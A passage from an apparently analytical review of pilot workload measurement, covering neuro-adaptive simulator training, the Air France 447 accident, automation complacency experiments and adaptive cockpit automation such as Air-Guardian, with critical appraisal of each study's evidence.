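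This plausibly saves time searching through recordings, but showing that trainees learn more from it would require a comparison with ordinary debriefing. A camera system from Cineon and Smart Eye, which tracks gaze without glasses or a headset, would need the same test. According to Halldale's *Eye Tracking Partnership Targets Cockpit Pilot Performance*, also from September 2026, the system offers "objective insight into pilot competency and cognition", but the companies give no results from trainees to support this. A camera can record that a pilot looked at the altimeter, but not whether the pilot took in the altitude.

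### Adaptive training as a loop

In adaptive training, software chooses the next exercise. It does so in a loop:

1. Estimate the trainee's workload during an exercise.
2. Compare the estimate with a target band.
3. Make the next exercise harder if the estimate is below the band and easier if it is above. Otherwise, keep the same level.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the workload estimate runs from 0 to 100 and the target band is 50 to 70. A trainee at level 3 has an estimate of 40, so the software moves them to level 4, where the estimate rises to 62. When practice brings it down to 45, the software moves them to level 5.

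It isn't clear which range of workload is best for training. In *Cardiac Function, Pupillometry, Subjective Workload and Performance of Commercial Pilots*, Clément-Coulson (2020) writes that practice works best near a trainee's maximum workload. Jaquess cites a study of balance training in which people learned more at moderate workload than at low or high workload. Balancing has little in common with flying an approach, so the best range may well depend on the task.

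A Dutch team, Van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, built a complete loop of this kind and described it in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (December 2025). They tested it on 15 Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots, half of whom had 35 flying hours or fewer. The pilots wore a virtual-reality headset and a 32-electrode EEG cap, and flew a simulated PC-7 training aircraft with a real stick and pedals.

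After each two-minute exercise, a model classified the pilot's workload as low or high from the EEG. The next exercise was one level harder if workload was low and one level easier if it was high. The five levels were clear weather, mist, thick fog, mist with a failed artificial horizon, and thick fog with a sloping bank of cloud that looked like the horizon. Every pilot flew five of these adaptive exercises, starting at level 3, and five in a fixed order from level 1 to level 5. They practised slowing down in level flight in one set and a full turn in the other, and the researchers balanced the order.

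The system had only two categories, so it had no target band in which a pilot could stay. Even with a perfect model, a pilot who found level 3 easy and level 4 hard would have kept switching between them.

For 5 of the 15 pilots, the model classified workload the same way after every exercise, whatever the level. A pilot always classified as having low workload would fly levels 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and one always classified as having high workload would fly levels 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The "adaptive" training for these five pilots was therefore also a fixed sequence. The researchers had trained the model on six other pilots, using a spoken memory task to create high workload. They suggest that it may have learned to detect listening, or doing two tasks at once, instead of workload in general.

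Adaptive training made no significant difference to the pilots' workload ratings, engagement, simulator sickness or flying accuracy. None of the pilots noticed that the exercises were adapting to their workload. After the researchers explained how the two versions differed, 10 of the 15 said they preferred the adaptive one. One liked not knowing what would come next, but a random order would also have been unpredictable. Van Weelden and colleagues recommend that future studies include a sham version that looks adaptive but isn't.

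The study could not have shown much about learning, because each pilot spent only ten minutes on each version. The researchers also scored the pilots' flying only during the exercises and didn't test them again later. The only difference in favour of adaptive training was that the pilots said they preferred it after hearing how it worked.

*Neuroadaptive Training via fNIRS in Flight Simulators* (Mark, Kraft and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, had more encouraging results. The researchers trained 12 people with no piloting experience in four sessions over two weeks. The participants practised landing, flying through rings and remembering instrument readings. For the control group, the difficulty level in the next session depended only on performance. For the other group, the researchers also considered oxygenated blood at the front of the brain. If it rose over a session, they lowered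 the next level by one, and if it fell, they raised the level by one, within limits.

This rule is safer than one based on brain recordings alone, because a trainee who gives up might show low brain activity, but their poor performance would keep them from advancing.

The group with brain recordings reached higher levels in the landing and memory tasks, partly because of the rule. After the first session, all the trainees were landing at least competently, but only that group moved up two levels. In the ring task, the control group reached the higher level, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the brain recordings kept the other group from advancing too fast. The level reached can't be the test of the method if higher and lower levels both count as success.

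Flying performance is better evidence. The group with brain recordings flew more smoothly in the landing task than the control group at the same level, but the groups' scores in the memory task did not differ significantly. The researchers didn't record participants' video game experience, and with only 12 participants, a few keen gamers in one group could have made a large difference.

### Sudden failures and drills that trainees expect

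Startle is an automatic reaction to something sudden, such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from realising that events don't match expectations. Both can raise a pilot's workload within seconds, because the pilot has to work out what is happening while flying the aircraft.

Halldale's *The Missing Pillar*, a trade article from November 2026, presents the views of Cristian Mandu, an airline captain and examiner. Mandu assumes performance will drop after a startling event and wants training to limit how far it drops and for how long. He has observed that pilots recover much faster when the failure has a "memory item", a short sequence of actions they know by heart. He proposes a general memory item for the many failures that don't have one.

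The new memory item makes sense if practised habits take up little mental capacity. But the proposal is based on Mandu's experience as a trainer, a reading of earlier research, and a survey in which pilots rated the failure of all engines as the most stressful emergency. A trial would have to compare how quickly pilots recover from failures they have not rehearsed, with and without the memory item.

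Drills that pilots expect leave out much of what makes a failure hard. Suppose a pilot has 10 seconds to respond to an engine failure and the correct actions take 8. If the pilot knows the engine is about to fail, the ratio of time needed to time available is 0.8. If the pilot first spends 6 seconds working out what has happened, the response takes 14 seconds and the ratio rises to 1.4. The drill still teaches the actions, but low workload during it is weak evidence that the pilot would cope with a real surprise.

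Tai and colleagues suggest randomising failures and weather changes. This would help, but trainees generally know that something will go wrong in a simulator session. Tai and colleagues also cite Tuhkala and colleagues, who found that pilots are more likely to recognise abnormal situations in a simulator than in real flight.

This also complicates one proposed use of Simvidence. Krisztian Makai, whose company AviatePro is helping to develop it, suggests tracking across several sessions how quickly a pilot recovers from startle. The pilot might recover faster because they handle surprises better, or because they have learned to expect one in every session.

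### What simulator fidelity guarantees

Fidelity is how closely a simulator resembles the aircraft. If the controls and handling are accurate, trainees can practise the movements and procedures they will use in flight. The Finnish F/A-18 simulator doesn't move, but it handles so much like the aircraft that the air force accepts it for annual check rides.

A simulator that handles like the aircraft may not produce the same workload. Tai and colleagues note that simulators can't fully reproduce the sensations of flight, that mistakes in them have no real consequences, and that their weather and failures are usually simpler. Pilots in Gateau and colleagues' study made more errors on the memory task in the aircraft than in the simulator, so a trainee with a little spare capacity in the simulator may have none in the aircraft.

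It also doesn't guarantee that skills will transfer to the aircraft. The direct test is to compare how much aircraft training people need with and without simulator practice. If trainees normally need 10 hours in the aircraft to reach a standard, and those with 5 hours of simulator practice need only 7, each simulator hour has saved 0.6 hours in the aircraft. The training studies by Tai, Tang, Jaquess, van Weelden, Mark and their colleagues all ended in the simulator, so none measured transfer.

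Tang and colleagues also tested 45 pilots with a median of 15 years' experience, who took an average of 179 seconds to fly the drone route. The trainees were slower than this on day 1 but faster by day 4. They had become very good at one exercise, but this doesn't show that they had become better pilots than the experienced group.

### Trainees' bodies as exam evidence

Trainees have good reason to care who sees their recordings. Mansikka and colleagues suggest that check rides could eventually include a workload limit, and pilots would have to reach the minimum score without exceeding that limit. Heart measures are not good enough to decide who passes, although the aim is reasonable, since a pilot who passes with no spare mental capacity may struggle in a real emergency.

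Ulvr and colleagues counted a student's heart rate as high if it was more than 30% above the student's resting rate. For someone with a resting rate of 70 beats per minute, that means above 91. They chose this threshold for convenience, because no validated one exists.

They also scaled students' heart-rate increases so that the smallest in the group scored 0 and the largest scored 100. If increases range from 5% to 45%, a student with an increase of 25% scores 50. If a very nervous classmate with an increase of 85% joins the group, that student's score falls to 25. Ulvr and colleagues describe their scores as exploratory. The scaling does no harm in a feasibility study, but in an exam it would make a student's result depend on their classmates.

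A workload limit might also fail candidates who are anxious about the exam but have plenty of capacity left, and telling them that their heart rate counts would probably make them more anxious. Candidates' own ratings of their workload would be no better, because they would have a reason to report a low one. An electrocardiogram can also reveal a heart problem, which could threaten a pilot's medical certificate.

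Makai says Simvidence will not grade pilots. The software compares each pilot only with their own baseline, and the instructor can check each flagged moment against the recording and hear the pilot's explanation. These are sensible safeguards, but an instructor who both leads the debriefing and grades the pilot can't easily ignore what the software flagged.

The purpose of the data may also change over time. Evidence-based training aims to give airline pilots general skills for unforeseen situations. Michael Varney, who helped create it, argues in Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure* (June 2026) that many such programmes have drifted towards assessment. Recordings made for debriefing could also end up being used for assessment unless the airline or school sets firm rules on who may see them and when to delete them. It should also let trainees refuse to be recorded without penalty. The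 students in Ulvr and colleagues' study took part voluntarily and gave written consent, but a trainee whose career depends on the instructor's opinion may not feel free to refuse.

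## What supervising automation does to a pilot's attention

Trainees in a simulator usually know that something is about to go wrong, whereas a pilot supervising an autopilot on an ordinary flight expects no problems and is nearly always right. As Bainbridge pointed out, automation leaves the pilot the cases it can't handle, and these often arise without warning. Automation can therefore lower a pilot's average workload while making the rare peaks worse.

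Suppose flying a ten-hour route by hand would take up 50% of a pilot's capacity, and a five-minute instrument failure would raise this to 80%. With an autopilot, monitoring takes up only 20%. But if the failure also disconnects the autopilot, the pilot has to take the controls, work out what the aircraft is doing and deal with the fault, which might demand 120%. Average workload over the flight falls from about 50% to 21%, but the pilot is now overloaded for five minutes. If the pilot's manual skills have faded, the peak will be even higher. An evaluator who compared only the averages would miss the most dangerous part of the flight.

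### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet on autopilot, with autothrust controlling engine power. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Both the autopilot and the pilots needed airspeed data, so the same fault disconnected the autopilot and gave the crew false speeds.

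| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit. |
| About 2:08 | The copilots turn 12 degrees left, probably to avoid bad weather. |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. The pilot flying takes over and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left display becomes valid again. |
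| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and goes on for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose further. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots learn early in training to recover by lowering the nose. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and the pilot flying raised the nose for much of the descent.

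According to the BEA, the pilot flying was struggling to keep the wings level while trying to make sense of the instruments. His colleague read out a rapidly changing list of fault messages and then tried to call the captain back, which left little attention for the angle of the nose. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The BEA thinks the crew may have been too busy to take in one more unusual sound.

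But nobody measured these pilots' workload, and they may instead have said nothing about the stall warning because they heard it and didn't believe it. In earlier incidents with false airspeeds, almost every crew that heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced thrust and later said he had the impression that they had speed. A pilot with spare mental capacity could have made the same mistake. The BEA's list of causes includes surprise and failure to understand the situation, but doesn't list high workload separately.

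In training, neither copilot had practised manual flying at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had done their stall exercises at low altitude, expecting the warning and with their response prepared. Within the previous few months they had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed, but it produced no fault messages, whereas the real failure produced a stream of them.

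The design of the cockpit made the problem harder to recognise. The flight computers had detected that the airspeed readings were inconsistent, but the cockpit displayed no message about it. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and at times indicated that the nose should go up. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system rejected its readings of the wing's angle to the air and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again, which restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying apparently responded to the warning by raising the nose, and it stopped.

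Training and design also affect workload. A clear message about airspeed would have made the task less demanding, and better training would have let this crew handle it with less of their capacity. It is therefore difficult to say how much of the accident was due to workload, although either change would have reduced that workload.

Before the accident, the copilots had been discussing the weather, considering a climb and changing course. The BEA believes this already occupied part of their attention, so the accident doesn't fit the picture of bored pilots who had stopped paying attention, either. Their workload probably rose from moderate to extreme within seconds. A running estimate based on the last 30 seconds of data would have included data from the calm cruise until 2:10:35, 16 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

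### Missing the failures of a steady machine

Experimenters can vary how reliable a machine is and count the failures people miss. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two such experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first.

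Twenty-four adults did three computer tasks that resembled those in NASA's task battery. They controlled the tracking and fuel tasks by hand, while automation monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block included 16 gauge faults. The automation normally detected and corrected them, but it sometimes missed one, and the participant then had to notice the fault and press a key within ten seconds of its start. The researchers told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and needed their supervision.

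For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of this group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. All participants worked four 30-minute sessions, and the automation stopped detecting faults in the last 20 minutes.

People whose automation alternated between levels of reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap was statistically significant from the second block onwards. The number of faults can't explain this, because people in both conditions had an average of 4.5 faults per block left to catch, assuming equal numbers at each level. When the automation stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught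 fewer faults than the other group.

It made no significant difference whether the constant automation missed two faults per block or seven. This is odd if people adjust their checking to a machine's reliability, since those with the worse machine had much more reason to watch it. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed opinion of a machine early on when its reliability is constant. But with 24 people split into four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

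In the 1993 paper, people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They were therefore able to watch a gauge for half an hour. They missed failures when they had other work to do and the reliability of the automation monitoring the gauges was constant.

This automation was all far less reliable than an airliner's autopilot, and people who see a failure every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than pilots who may not see one for months. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

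### Where pilots' thoughts go

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked pilots what they were thinking about while using automation. Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an approach route into New York's JFK airport in a NASA simulator. Two points on the route had altitude targets, and one also had a speed target. The pilots could either let the flight computer plan and fly the descent or plan it themselves and enter each altitude and speed.

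Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, about some other aspect of the flight (such as planning ahead), or about something unrelated. Each pilot answered eight times.

| Situation when asked | Task at hand | Rest of the flight | Unrelated | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 50% | 29% | 21% | 24 |
| More automation | 27% | 56% | 18% | 120 |
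| Missing a target | 50% | 43% | 7% | 28 |
| Meeting a target | 26% | 53% | 21% | 116 |
| Operating the automation | 47% | 51% | 2% | 43 |
| Not operating it | 24% | 52% | 25% | 101 |

Pilots using more automation thought more about the rest of the flight, as its designers would hope, and did not report more unrelated thoughts. Their minds wandered when things were going well, at either level of automation, and when they had nothing to enter into the system.

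This looks more like sensible timing than negligence, because pilots who were missing a target rarely let their minds wander. But pilots chose their own level of automation, so those who chose less automation may have been in harder situations. Casner and Schooler also didn't test how much the pilots knew about their situation, so it isn't clear whether a wandering mind would have made them slower to notice a fault.

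The approach was also short and busy, and the pilots knew somebody was evaluating them. Casner and Schooler expect more mind wandering on long flights. In another of their studies, described by UC Santa Barbara, pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time, which often made them miss events. Side tasks, such as talking to controllers, kept the pilots from getting tired but caused them to miss things too. Giving a bored pilot more to do may therefore replace mind wandering with another distraction.

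### Where pilots' eyes go

Automation also changes which instruments pilots look at. In *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues (2022) had 20 Airbus A320 pilots fly approaches in a full flight simulator, which reproduces the whole cockpit. The pilots worked in pairs and took turns flying and monitoring. The autopilot was always off. They flew once with both the flight director and autothrust, once with the flight director alone, and once with neither.

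With the flight director and autothrust both on, the pilot flying spent more time looking at the attitude display, where the flight director's bars appear, and less time looking at the deviation from the correct path than when both were off. Autothrust also reduced the time spent looking at speed and engine instruments when the flight director was on. It is reasonable for pilots to look less at what a system is controlling for them, but this leaves them less information to judge whether its guidance is right. On Air France 447, the pilot flying may have followed flight director bars that he should have switched off.

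A second pilot could compensate by looking elsewhere. In Mercier and colleagues' study, the monitoring pilot's gaze was more spread out than the flying pilot's, and the time spent on each instrument did not change significantly with the level of automation. But Jarvis, in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that both pilots looked less at the attitude display when the autopilot was switched on. The flying pilot's average time on it fell from 212.8 to 47.8 seconds, and the monitoring pilot's from 58.5 to 39.8. Both looked more at the navigation display. If both pilots neglect the same instrument, the second pilot gives less protection than one would expect.

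### Why people monitor badly

There are several explanations for why people miss automation failures. One is that monitoring provides too little stimulation, so attention drifts. Another is that watching for rare events is tiring and gradually exhausts a person's attention. A third is that people reasonably trust a machine that usually works and spend their attention on something else. They make different predictions about workload:

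| Explanation | Workload before a missed failure | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little stimulation | Low | More to do |
| Exhausted attention | High or rising, even if little is happening | Rest or shorter watches |
| Reasonable trust | Low or high, depending on other tasks | A reason to check the machine more often |

Trust fits Parasuraman and colleagues' main result better than exhaustion or lack of stimulation does. Exhaustion fits poorly because people whose automation had constant reliability did the same tasks for the same length of time as people whose automation had alternating reliability, but only the first group missed most of the failures. Lack of stimulation also fits poorly, because everyone had two other tasks, and people did better when they had only the gauges to watch. But if people watched an unreliable machine no more closely than a fairly reliable one, their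 trust was poorly calibrated.

But a missed fault doesn't prove that someone trusted the machine too much. If a fault is visible for 10 seconds and a person glances at the gauge every 20 seconds, they will miss about half of the faults, however alert they are. Glancing more often would take attention from the tracking and fuel tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails and how much a missed fault matters, so it is unfair to call the person complacent without knowing either.

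Lack of stimulation is more plausible in a long cruise. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) compared fully automated cruise with cruise in which pilots controlled the thrust. With autothrust off, the pilots' EEG showed less drowsiness and they reacted significantly faster, while their workload did not rise significantly. A small amount of work seems to have kept them more alert. But a pilot who reacts quickly might still overlook a fault elsewhere while adjusting thrust.

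Each explanation may be right in different conditions. A workload measure could help tell boredom from exhaustion if it is sensitive to differences at low workload and fatigue doesn't affect it in the same way as boredom does. EEG alpha power would be a poor choice because it rises with both mind wandering and mental fatigue. No overall workload figure could identify misplaced trust, because a pilot busy with the radio would have a high reading without ever checking the autopilot, while one with nothing else to do might have a low reading and check it constantly. Eye tracking would be more useful for this, since it at least records whether the pilot looked.

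### When automation frees capacity

Mercier and colleagues' study shows that automation can make flying much easier. The pilots' average NASA-TLX score was 24 with the flight director and autothrust, 44 with the flight director alone and 85.9 with neither. The reported statistics imply that these comparisons used only nine sets of ratings. Pilots also strayed further from the correct path without either system, and 5 of the 20 had to abandon an approach because it was unstable.

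Part of this benefit may come from habit. Airline pilots normally fly with these systems, so switching them off removes both the help and the way of flying they have practised most. Pilots who regularly flew without them would probably find doing so less demanding. Still, a quarter of these professional pilots failed to stabilise an approach in a 15-knot crosswind, which is a strong argument against making pilots fly by hand just to keep their attention on the task.

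Automating one task can also improve a person's performance on others. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do the tracking, gauge and fuel tasks by hand for ten minutes, then automated one task for ten minutes before returning it to manual control. People tracked more accurately when the gauge or fuel task was automated, and they responded faster to gauge faults when the tracking or fuel task was automated. The benefit generally shrank with practice.

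Performance did not suffer when manual control returned, so taking over from automation doesn't always produce a harmful peak in workload. But the participants had been away from the task for only ten minutes, they had done the same sequence several times, and their displays still worked. The Air France pilots got control back unexpectedly, near the aircraft's maximum altitude, with false speeds on their displays.

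Automation seems most likely to help when it takes over continuous manual control, the pilot has something useful to do with the freed attention, and the pilot can prepare to take back control. Accidents are a poor guide to how often automation helps, because investigators study flights on which a crew failed to recover from a fault. An autopilot that keeps a tired pilot from drifting off altitude leaves no accident to investigate.

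## Automation that responds to the pilot's state

Software could take over tasks when pilots are overloaded and give them back when pilots have capacity to spare. This could reduce both the underload of a quiet cruise and the sudden peak in workload when something fails, and it is one of the main reasons for wanting a continuous workload estimate. Laboratory versions have improved people's performance in some experiments, but it is often unclear whether the timing of the help mattered or people benefited from having help at all.

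### Three ways to divide the work

With fixed automation, designers decide in advance which tasks the machine does. The engine computers on a modern airliner, for example, always control the fuel flow. With adaptable automation, the pilot changes the division of work, for example by switching on an autopilot. Adaptive automation changes its share of the work by itself, in response to the situation or the pilot's state.

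Adaptive automation can work without sensors on the pilot. Hamann and Carstengerdes give the example of Airbus autopilots, which change mode according to the phase of flight. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues list several possible triggers: a critical event, the operator's performance, a model that predicts the operator's behaviour, a physiological signal, or some combination of these.

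A critical event such as an engine failure is easy to detect, but it would trigger the same help for a novice and a captain. Their performance differs, but pilots do little in cruise that can be scored, which is why so much research has gone into physiological signals despite their poor specificity.

### The parts of an adaptive loop

Software might estimate a pilot's workload on a scale from 0 to 100 and take over the fuel checks when the estimate goes above 70. The estimate is the trigger and 70 is the threshold. The designer also has to consider how quickly the software should react, which task it should take over, and how the pilot gets the task back.

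The delay comes mostly from averaging. If the estimate is an average over the last 30 seconds and the pilot's workload jumps from 40 to 90, the estimate takes 18 seconds to reach 70.

The choice of task also matters, because taking over the fuel checks would do little for a pilot who is struggling to hold altitude. When workload falls again, the automation hands the fuel checks back, perhaps with one tank already lower than it should be. The pilot then has to find out what happened in the meantime, which is extra work.

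### Why one threshold is not enough

In the invented series below, the pilot's workload stays near 70 for a minute and then falls. To keep the example simple, the help has no effect on the estimates.

| Time (seconds) | Estimate | Help on above 70, otherwise off | Help on above 70, off below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | Off | Off |
| 10 | 72 | On | On |
| 20 | 68 | Off | On |
| 30 | 71 | On | On |
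| 40 | 69 | Off | On |
| 50 | 74 | On | On |
| 60 | 67 | Off | On |
| 70 | 58 | Off | On |
| 80 | 48 | Off | Off |

With a single threshold, the automation takes over the fuel checks and returns them to the pilot three times in under a minute. Setting separate thresholds for switching the automation on and off reduces this to once. Engineers call this two-threshold design hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to keep the heating from constantly switching on and off.

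A single threshold can make the software turn help on and off repeatedly, even if the workload estimate is perfect, because the help lowers the workload that triggered it. If a pilot's workload is 75 without help and 60 with it, and the threshold is between the two, the software will turn the help on when it measures 75, turn it off when it measures 60, and repeat this indefinitely.

To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the drop in workload that help provides, which is 15 points here. With thresholds of 70 and 60, a pilot whose workload fell to 59 with help would get the task back, but workload would then rise to 74 and the pilot would lose the task again. With thresholds of 70 and 50, the pilot gets the task back at 49 and keeps it, because workload rises only to 64. The disadvantage is that help lasts longer than necessary. For example, a pilot at 52 keeps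 getting help, even though workload without it would be 67 and the pilot could manage alone.

### Loops that track engagement

The first well-known experiment, reported in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995), used an adaptive loop to test brain measures of engagement. The loop switched a task between manual and automatic control based on people's EEG, and the researchers compared several formulas for engagement under two opposite switching rules.

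Under the first rule, negative feedback, the task became automatic when engagement rose and manual when it fell, so each switch should reverse the change that caused it. The second rule, positive feedback, did the opposite, so each switch should reinforce the change. If a formula tracks engagement, the task should switch often under negative feedback and stay in one mode for longer under positive feedback. Of the four candidate formulas, beta ÷ (alpha + theta), now known as the engagement index, showed this pattern best.

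Frequent switching was a sign of success in this experiment, although it would be a nuisance in a cockpit. The experiment had only six participants and reported data only on the switching, as Freeman (1995) notes in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*. It tested the index and didn't show that anybody performed better.

Freeman repeated the experiment with 36 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick. The software used one of three formulas to calculate each student's engagement over 40 seconds, updated it every 2 seconds, and switched according to whether it was rising or falling. Only one formula, the engagement index, consistently produced more switches under negative feedback.

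Freeman also measured tracking error during manual control, though technical problems limited these data to 18 students. The average error was 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive feedback (12.03). But positive feedback takes work away from people whose attention is drifting, which is undesirable in a cockpit, so this comparison doesn't show that negative feedback is better than ordinary automation.

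Bailey and colleagues made a more useful comparison. In their first experiment, 40 students did a tracking task, managed resources and watched an automated system for failures. For half of them, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic according to their own EEG. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as someone in the first group, regardless of their own EEG. Both groups had the same amount of automation, but only the first group's automation responded to their own state.

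The matching made no significant difference to performance on any task, but it improved situation awareness among students prone to complacency about automation. This is encouraging because they most need help with monitoring. However, the groups were small and the finding needs repeating.

### Help for people who are overloaded

Other researchers have used the loop to help people when they are busy. In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell had operators fly simulated uncrewed aircraft while a neural network classified their workload from physiological signals. Operators got help with the task when the network detected high workload. This improved their performance more than help given at random times did. The improvement was also larger when the researchers set the difficult level of the task for each operator instead of using a group average.

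The comparison with random help suggests that the timing mattered. This seems to conflict with the first experiment by Bailey and colleagues, in which timing made no difference to performance. One possible reason is that help is more useful to someone who is overloaded than to someone whose engagement is merely rising. The tasks, signals and participants also differed, so the two experiments can't establish the reason.

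Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested a similar loop with 12 air traffic control students in Toulouse finishing three years of training. Each student first handled easy and hard traffic for three minutes each, so that the software could learn to distinguish the two from the student's EEG. It was right 75% of the time on average in these recordings. The software then averaged its estimates over 30 seconds and compared the result with a single threshold set for each student.

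When the estimate was above the threshold, the radar display changed in four ways:

- It showed only critical alerts.
- It highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio.
- It used a more noticeable animation for collision alerts.
- It hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector.

Every student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with this help available and one without. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. The help came on significantly more often in the hard part. When it was available, the students' EEG workload index was lower in the hard part (p = 0.04), and they worked the interface faster over the whole scenario (p = 0.045).

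The students' NASA-TLX ratings were lower with help, but not significantly (p = 0.068). Aricò and colleagues nevertheless describe the ratings as confirming the EEG result. The questionnaire covered the whole 15 minutes, including the easy part, so a real benefit may not have shown up in the ratings. But the EEG result may overstate the benefit, because hiding aircraft leaves less to look at, which could change brain activity without freeing much capacity for decisions.

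A larger problem is that no controllers worked with the four display changes on all the time. A clearer collision alert might speed up controllers whenever it is on. If so, the simplest solution would be to leave it on permanently and do without the electrodes.

### Professional pilots and the choice to accept help

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested handover with 24 Army aviators in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, which the US Army published in November 2025. The aviators averaged about 2,590 flight hours and worked on a version of NASA's task battery in which software could automate any of the four tasks.

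The software triggered help based on the pilots' tasks rather than their physiology, because the researchers consider it infeasible at present to turn noisy physiological signals into reliable actions. They calculated in advance how demanding each of 192 combinations of tasks would be, and the software used these figures to estimate workload over the past 10 seconds and predict it 5 seconds ahead. When workload became too high, the software automated the task whose removal should reduce it the most, and when workload became too low, it returned a task to the pilot. Because the software responded only to task demand, a tired pilot would have received the same help as a fresh one.

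Each pilot worked under four conditions. The software either suggested a change and let the pilot make it, or made the change itself. The display either explained what the automation was doing and why, or gave little explanation.

Pilots understood the situation better when they could choose, and their trust in the automation better matched what it could do. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the explanatory display increased workload and reduced understanding. Reading an explanation takes attention, and the pilots already had four tasks to watch. The best combination was a sparse display with voluntary changes, and the worst was an explanatory display with forced ones.

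The experiment can't show whether adaptive automation is better than fixed automation, because all four conditions were adaptive. But its results give designers a reason to have the automation ask the pilot before taking over a task, at least when the pilot can answer.

Bailey and colleagues' second experiment shows that choosing when to use automation can also be a burden. Students could press a button to automate the tracking task for 10 seconds. They managed resources less well and reported higher workload than students who got the same schedule of automation but didn't control it. The students with the button had to notice for themselves that they needed help, and do so again every 10 seconds. An overloaded pilot would find that hard to do while also managing the flight. The Army pilots only had to respond to a suggestion, which probably took less effort.

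### Air-Guardian and the pilot's gaze

*Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes Air-Guardian, a system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that takes control when a pilot appears to be looking in the wrong place. A neural network, the "guardian", learns to fly by imitating expert flights. It receives the same view as the pilot and calculates its own control commands throughout the flight.

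The software also calculates how strongly each part of the image affects the network's commands. This produces a map of the network's "attention", which the software compares with the pilot's gaze from an eye tracker. To reduce the map to a single point, it takes a weighted average:

centre = sum of (weight × position) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose the network's map has a weight of 3 at position 20 and a weight of 1 at position 40 along one line of the image. The centre is (3 × 20 + 1 × 40) ÷ 4, or 25. If the pilot is looking at position 60, the distance from the centre is 35. With a threshold of 25, the guardian takes over, then returns control to the pilot when the distance falls to 25 or less.

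This distance measure works badly when two places matter equally. With equal weights at positions 10 and 70, the centre is at 40, where there may be nothing to see. A pilot looking straight at either place would be 30 away from the centre, and the automation would take control of the aircraft. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network that tends to concentrate on the goal, and they accept that other types would need additional criteria.

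The researchers tested the guardian with six people who had not trained for the task. Each steered a simulated aircraft through a canyon 10 times with the guardian and 10 times without it. Collisions occurred in 46% of flights without it and 23% with it. They used untrained people because their network, which had learned from two hours of expert flying, was no better than a professional pilot.

In a second test, six people flew a small drone towards a red camping chair, eight times with the guardian and eight times without it. With the guardian, the drone's greatest distance from the straight path was about 17% smaller and its top speed was about 29% lower. For this test, the researchers describe replacing the human's gaze with the attention map of a network that imitated a pilot. They report the drone flights that used eye tracking in a supplement.

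The large improvement in the canyon may have little to do with gaze. If the guardian flies better than an untrained person, collisions should fall whenever it takes over, even at random. Yin and colleagues report no comparison with random takeovers like the one in Wilson and Russell's experiment. They also acknowledge that nothing checks the pilot's control inputs when the pilot's gaze matches the network's attention.

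The system doesn't estimate workload either. A pilot can look at the right place and be too busy to take in what is there, or look away for a good reason, such as checking a fault that isn't in the network's inputs. In June 2026, a Forbes article featured by MIT News in *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* praised Air-Guardian as "a model for how the virtual co-pilot relationship should work". That claim goes further than the evidence, which comes from six novices in a canyon simulation and some short flights towards a chair.

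### What a warning, a takeover and a landing require

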